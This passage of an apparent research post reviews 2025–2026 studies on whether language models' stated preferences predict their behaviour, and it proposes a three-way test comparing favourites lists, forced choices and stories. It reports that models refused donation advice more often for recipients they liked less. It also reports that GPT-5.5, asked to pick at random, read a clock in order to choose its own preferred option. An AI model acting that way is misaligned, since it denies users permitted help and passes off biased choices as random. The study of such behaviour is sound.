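One reader suspected that the models could detect that the competition was fake. According to the post's reply, harmful outcomes, such as funding for bioweapons, did change the writing in the same kind of prompt, and the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point is only partly convincing, because a model trained to avoid bioweapons might write worse when they are mentioned, whether or not it treats the sponsor as real.

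The reader suggested looking inside the models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a simple statistical readout of a model's internal activity that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. Applying this readout to the competition prompts might show whether a model represents the pandas as a preferred outcome while it writes.

Another reader asked how people would behave. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test people, and they think their conclusion holds regardless. But someone who would much rather save pandas than cockroaches might not write a better essay about bike lanes to help the pandas. If people showed no difference either, the result would be better evidence about the task than about whether models have desires.

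The third objection was that Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, had already found preferences that affect behaviour. They asked five models to rate their motivation for tasks such as explaining code and counting to a billion. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, and their ratings correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of their work.

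The two studies are compatible. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, so a high rating may partly be a forecast that the model will do the task well, as the post points out. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the reward. In Nahum and colleagues' study, incentives such as a promised $1,000 raised the models' reported motivation but didn't consistently improve their work. Telling the models that the task was pointless did make their work worse.

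### Advice, refusals and random picks

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five models' preferences among possible donation recipients. Rankings from paired choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings that the models wrote out in full. The researchers supplied the recipients' names for both measures, so this result doesn't show that a free list would agree as closely.

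The preferences predicted some behaviours much better than others:

- When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the advice correlated with the model's own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98.
- All five models refused more often to give this advice when the recipients were ones they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.
- When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for those they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect.
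- On longer tasks that required tools, the recipient made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a small one.

The donation advice is a weak test of whether preferences predict behaviour, because "Which should I donate to?" is nearly the same question as "Which do you prefer?" The refusals are better evidence, since nobody asked the models to refuse. The small or absent effects on accuracy fit Zhou and Ackerman's results. Slama and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training may outweigh a model's preferences when it does a task for a user.

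In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, they asked the same models to settle a dispute between friends by choosing one of two activities completely at random. Although the user had not asked for a preference, GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity.

Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of randomness lowered the correlation to 0.53. The model often read the time before deciding which activity it stood for, so it could pick the one it had rated higher. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The models may also have been picking what they thought was best for the friends, as their ratings of this were very similar to their preference ratings. The preference ratings usually predicted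 the picks better, but Betley and colleagues couldn't rule that explanation out.

In a smaller experiment, models were told to send money with a tool that always failed. They tried more often for recipients they had rated higher, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.62 between ratings and number of attempts. This is some evidence that preferences can affect persistence, but there were at most 17 recipients, so the estimates are rough.

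Other studies found that preferences measured in one task don't always carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in preference questions than in strategic games. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favour them when selecting candidates. Free lists also depend on associations, so they may not predict a model's choices either.

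These results suggest that a model's list of favourites is more likely to predict its choices between acceptable options, such as which animal to put in a story, than how hard it works.

### A proposed three-way test

A proposed design, which a researcher could run now on ten or so models, compares favourites lists, forced choices and stories for the same 40 animals. Pilot lists would supply 20 animals that score high on favourites lists and ten that score high only on neutral lists. The researcher would add ten that the models rarely name.

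1. **Lists.** Collect 1,000 favourites lists and 1,000 neutral lists of five animals from each model, spread over 50 wordings of each question. Calculate Smith's S for each animal.
2. **Choices.** Ask about all 780 pairs in both orders and ten wordings, which makes 15,600 questions per model. Label the options with two letters drawn at random for each pair, as Chawla and colleagues did, so that no animal benefits from a model's liking for "A". Fit a Bradley–Terry scale.
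3. **Stories.** Ask for 1,000 short stories that need an animal but don't specify one, using 20 different prompts, such as "Write a story about a child who befriends an animal." Count how often each of the 40 is the main animal.

Every list, answer and story would come from a new conversation. The stories need no invented sponsor or competition, so a model would have less reason to suspect a test. The researcher could add Betley and colleagues' task as a second behaviour by asking the model to pick one of two animals at random as a school mascot.

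The analysis would use partial correlations to allow for the neutral list. Each hypothesis predicts a different result:

| Hypothesis | Favourites lists and choices | Favourites lists and stories |
|---|---|---|
| The model has preferences that also affect other outputs | agree after allowing for the neutral list | agree after allowing for the neutral list |
| The model has a settled answer to questions about favourites, with no wider effect | agree after allowing for the neutral list | no agreement beyond the neutral list |
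| Familiarity drives all three measures | agree only before allowing for the neutral list | agree only before allowing for the neutral list |
| The format of the question determines the answer | little agreement even before allowing for the neutral list | no prediction |

If the lists predicted the stories but not the choices, none of these hypotheses would explain the result. The lists would then be the better guide to behaviour, and the researcher would have to look for a fault in the paired questions.

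Foxes and owls may be common in every model's stories simply because they are common in children's books. To allow for this, the researcher could take each animal's list score and share of stories for each model and subtract the average of each measure across models. The researcher could then check whether a model that lists octopuses unusually often also writes about them unusually often. This comparison would miss any preference that all the models share, so the study should report the results with and without the subtraction.

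The number of animals matters more than the number of runs. A partial correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.78 with 20 animals, and roughly 0.2 to 0.7 with 40. The researcher should also report the correlation among the 20 favourites alone, because animals that almost any model would rank low could inflate the overall agreement.

Before collecting the main data, the researcher would publish a rule for reading the results. For example, two measures could count as agreeing if the whole interval is above zero, and as not agreeing if it is all below 0.4. Anything else would be inconclusive. The rule should also cover how many models have to show an effect. Slama and colleagues decided in advance that an effect in two of their five models would be weak evidence of a general pattern, in three moderate evidence, and in four or more strong evidence. By that standard, their reading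 questions gave only weak evidence that preferences affect accuracy.
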